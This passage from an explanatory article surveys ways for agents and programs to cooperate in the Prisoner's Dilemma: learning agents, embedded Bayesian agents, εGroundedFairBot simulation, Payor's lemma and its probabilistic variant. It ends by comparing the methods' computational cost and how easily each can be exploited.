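A BRIA ignores how its choice affects later rounds, so fear of retaliation can't explain why it cooperates. Consider a hypothesis that recommends defection and promises slightly more than 1. If the opponent cooperated in every test of this hypothesis, each test would earn 2 and the agent could not go on rejecting it. Cooperation can therefore last only if the opponent also defects in about half of the tests or more, which means the two players' defections must coincide much more often than independent random experiments would. The players must also be too complex for each other's hypotheses to predict. Otherwise a hypothesis could recommend defection, promise exactly what defection will earn in that round, and always be right.

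The theorem guarantees that a suitable pair of BRIAs exists, but not that two BRIAs built by different people will be such a pair. It also covers much less attractive outcomes, such as one where the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 51 percent of the time, which gives the first an average payoff of 0.02 and the second 1.49.

### Treating one's choice as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues want similar agents to cooperate without having to read each other's code. Their embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, can treat their own choices as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Two agents may be similar because they share an origin, such as two AI systems built from the same base model, or because they independently arrived at similar solutions.

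How similar the agents must be to cooperate depends on the game. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and *q* the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. With the payoffs above, and counting only the current round, cooperating is worth 2*p* − 1 and defecting is worth 2*q*, so the agent cooperates if *p* − *q* is greater than one half. For exact twins the difference is 1. An agent that estimates *p* at 70 percent and *q* at 30 percent defects, even though it regards its choice as good evidence about the other player's.

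An agent's prior can lead it to expect other agents to be similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues study a prior that gives simpler universes more weight, which favors universes whose agents run similar programs because these take less code to describe. They prove that under this prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents. But a little information is not enough for agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

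They also prove that these agents, provided they have a grain of truth, converge approximately to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium that isn't subjective, each agent responds to the true correlations, but the theorem doesn't establish convergence to one. An agent that always cooperates never sees what happens when it defects, so its value for *q* can stay wrong forever. The same is true of *p* for an agent that always defects. The theorem is therefore compatible with both lasting cooperation and lasting defection, depending on the prior.

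Embedded agents avoid Garrabrant's trap because they don't experiment. If they defected at random, they would collect evidence that the other player's action doesn't depend on theirs.

### Running the other program

An agent that can read its opponent's code can also run it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, start from εGroundedFairBot, a program Oesterheld published in 2019. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

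When two copies meet, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so if ε is 5 percent, the chain takes 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running its opponent, and each program above it copies the move of the one below. The two copies therefore always cooperate, although each would cooperate without running the other in only one game out of 20.

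A program that always defects gets 2 in those 5 percent of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.10, compared with 1 if it had cooperated. It also can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it can't distinguish between the two.

εGroundedFairBot is itself an imitator, so a learner that explores may still go wrong against it. If the learner's experiments depend on truly random numbers, a fresh run of its program won't reproduce today's random defection. The learner earns 2 and draws the wrong conclusion. If the numbers come from a formula in the learner's code, the simulation reproduces them, and each experimental defection usually meets with another defection. The simulator then plays the part of the stronger predictor.

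The simulation method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average when ε is 5 percent, and the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game where this fails. Each player earns 6 if all three cooperate, but player 2 can earn 11 by defecting. To make that unprofitable, player 1 has to punish player 2 and player 3 has to defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 sees one of the others defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was responding to a defection.

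Their solution gives all the programs a shared list of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds come before the real one. Each program simulates all the players in those earlier rounds, giving them a shortened list so that they have fewer rounds to simulate and the chain must end. Each program therefore works from the whole history instead of a single move. The programs can then reach any jointly possible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. Without shared random numbers, simulation still solves the three-player game above, but Cooper and colleagues prove that it can't reach every outcome available to programs that compare source code.

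### Payor's lemma

Simulation replaces the proof with a run of the program. James Payor found a way to keep the proof and make it much shorter. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presents his lemma:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x → x as trustworthiness, meaning that the group cooperates if it can prove that it will. The premise then states that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof has six steps:

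1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because an implication is true whenever its second part is.
2. So if PA proves x, it also proves □x → x. PA can verify this, which gives □x → □(□x → x).
3. The premise is □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

Löb's theorem would also lead from step 4 to x, but Payor's lemma doesn't need it because its premise is stronger. The group must be willing to act on a proof that it is trustworthy, before it has a proof that it will cooperate. With this premise, the argument needs no self-referential sentence like the ψ in Critch's bounded theorem. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that first establishes Löb's theorem.

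In his application, three agents each have a proof system that extends PA. Each agent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". By the same argument, all three cooperate.

A comment under Critch's post describes a program for the two-player case that cooperates exactly when it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". No opponent can exploit this program, because whenever it cooperates, PA can verify that it found the required proof. Its cooperation is therefore provable, and by the implication it proved, the opponent cooperates too.

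These programs are meant to stop the regress by making a choice. An agent supposes that its opponent will find it cooperative, checks how the opponent would respond, and cooperates if the response is good. A follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), presents five such designs, but according to a later edit, they may be closer to Löb's theorem than they first seemed. All five allow proofs of any length. Critch stated a version for proofs of limited length in the comments under his own post, but he hadn't yet worked out the exact lengths.

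### The lemma with probabilities

Löb's theorem fails if we replace "PA proves x" with "the agent strongly believes x". An agent that thinks x is very unlikely, and knows this, can be confident that "if I strongly believe x, then x is true", because it knows it doesn't strongly believe x. If Löb's theorem held for belief, the agent would have to strongly believe x, even though it thinks x is very unlikely.

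The proof fails at the step from strong belief in "a → b" and in a to strong belief in b. Suppose strong belief means a probability above 90 percent. If "a → b" and a are each more than 90 percent likely, it only follows that b is more than 80 percent likely, and repeating the step weakens the conclusion further.

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, noticed that Payor's proof uses this step only once, in line 2, and only for a special case. There the second sentence follows logically from the first, so it can't be less likely. Two assumptions about the system are then enough:

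- If it proves a, it proves that a has probability 1.
- If it proves a → b, it proves that b is at least as probable as a.

With these two assumptions, the six steps are valid for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The assumptions may be less harmless than they look, because they require a system to prove facts about its own probabilities, and such systems can contain sentences like "my probability is below one half". Demski noted that the two assumptions are consistent with each other, since one could give every sentence probability 1. He left open whether they are also consistent with the ordinary laws of probability.

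Later that year, Kumar tried to close this gap in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), using a theory of self-referential probability that Paul Christiano and colleagues had proposed and shown to be consistent. In that theory, if an agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, the agent is certain that the probability lies between them. Kumar described a group in which each member has its own confidence threshold, and argued that everyone cooperates once the evidence exceeds the highest threshold.

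The argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected in the comments that this is false in Christiano's theory. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability below 1". If L had a probability below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of L. L must therefore have probability 1. This makes L false, so a sound system doesn't prove it. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused, but stood by some of its intuitions. The probabilities in Christiano's theory are also uncomputable.

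A commenter there considered less reliable agents, which cooperate with high probability, but not certainty, when their condition is met. If that probability is above 90 percent for each of three agents, the chance that all three cooperate is above 70 percent. Demski found it interesting that the argument still works for unreliable agents, but pointed out that it only proves something about the agents' estimates. Whether they really cooperate depends on how good those estimates are.

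The probabilistic lemma is unfinished, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes it as something that may work out. Even a complete version would fall short of learned cooperation, because someone would first have to prove from the agents' code that they will cooperate under certain conditions. In *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025), Demski adds that the strategy assumes a known game where the meaning of "cooperate" is already clear. He had not found a general decision procedure based on the lemma.

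### Differences in code, cost and exploitation

Programs that look for matching text need the least computation, but they break down when the text changes. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, recalls taking part in a tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entries, he says, cooperated with any program that contained a particular string announcing its cooperation, though a defector can contain the string too. Filan doubted that the strategy quite makes sense, but thought it could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

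Agents that search for proofs can cooperate even when their code differs, as Critch showed for a wide class of programs. But cooperation can fail if one agent reasons in PA and the other in PA+1, even though someone who trusts both systems would hardly care which one an opponent uses. Cooper and colleagues also note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas a simulator only has to run it. Agents that learn don't need to see any code, but to cooperate, BRIAs need their defections to coincide, and embedded agents need a prior that makes them expect to be similar enough to each other.

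The methods differ just as much in how much computation they need. An exhaustive proof search takes time exponential in its limit, while the two-player simulator runs about 1/ε programs. The version with shared random numbers needs more computation. If the programs never store a result, each extra imaginary round multiplies the number of runs by four in a three-player game, so ten rounds take about a million runs. A BRIA needs only slightly more computing time per round than its hypotheses, but it may need a great many rounds. The embedded agents' guarantee for a broad class of universes relies on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute.

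Programs like DupocBot and the modal agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* never cooperate with a defector. The simulator cooperates with one in a fraction ε of games. A BRIA can lose many early rounds and is guaranteed only to average at least its maximin in the long run. An embedded agent with a grain of truth learns to predict a constant defector correctly. It then expects cooperating to be worth about −1, so it stops cooperating if it considers only the current round.

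Levine suggests using logical induction to give an agent degrees of confidence about its opponent when it doesn't yet have a proof. This would help the agent predict what the opponent will do, but Garrabrant's agent already predicts well and still learns to defect.

To match proof-based cooperation, learners would need a theorem like Critch's for programs with different code. It would specify a class of computable learners in advance and show that any two of them, built separately and with similar computing limits, cooperate in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It would also have to show that each learner earns at least the mutual-defection payoff against every opponent, and give the number of rounds this takes. Oesterheld and colleagues' result shows only that some pairs cooperate. A further test is whether such a learner would earn about 105 dollars from Garrabrant's predictor. No BRIA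 whose hypotheses have access to the forecast will pass this test, so a learner that passes must sometimes reject a hypothesis whose promised payoffs have never fallen short.
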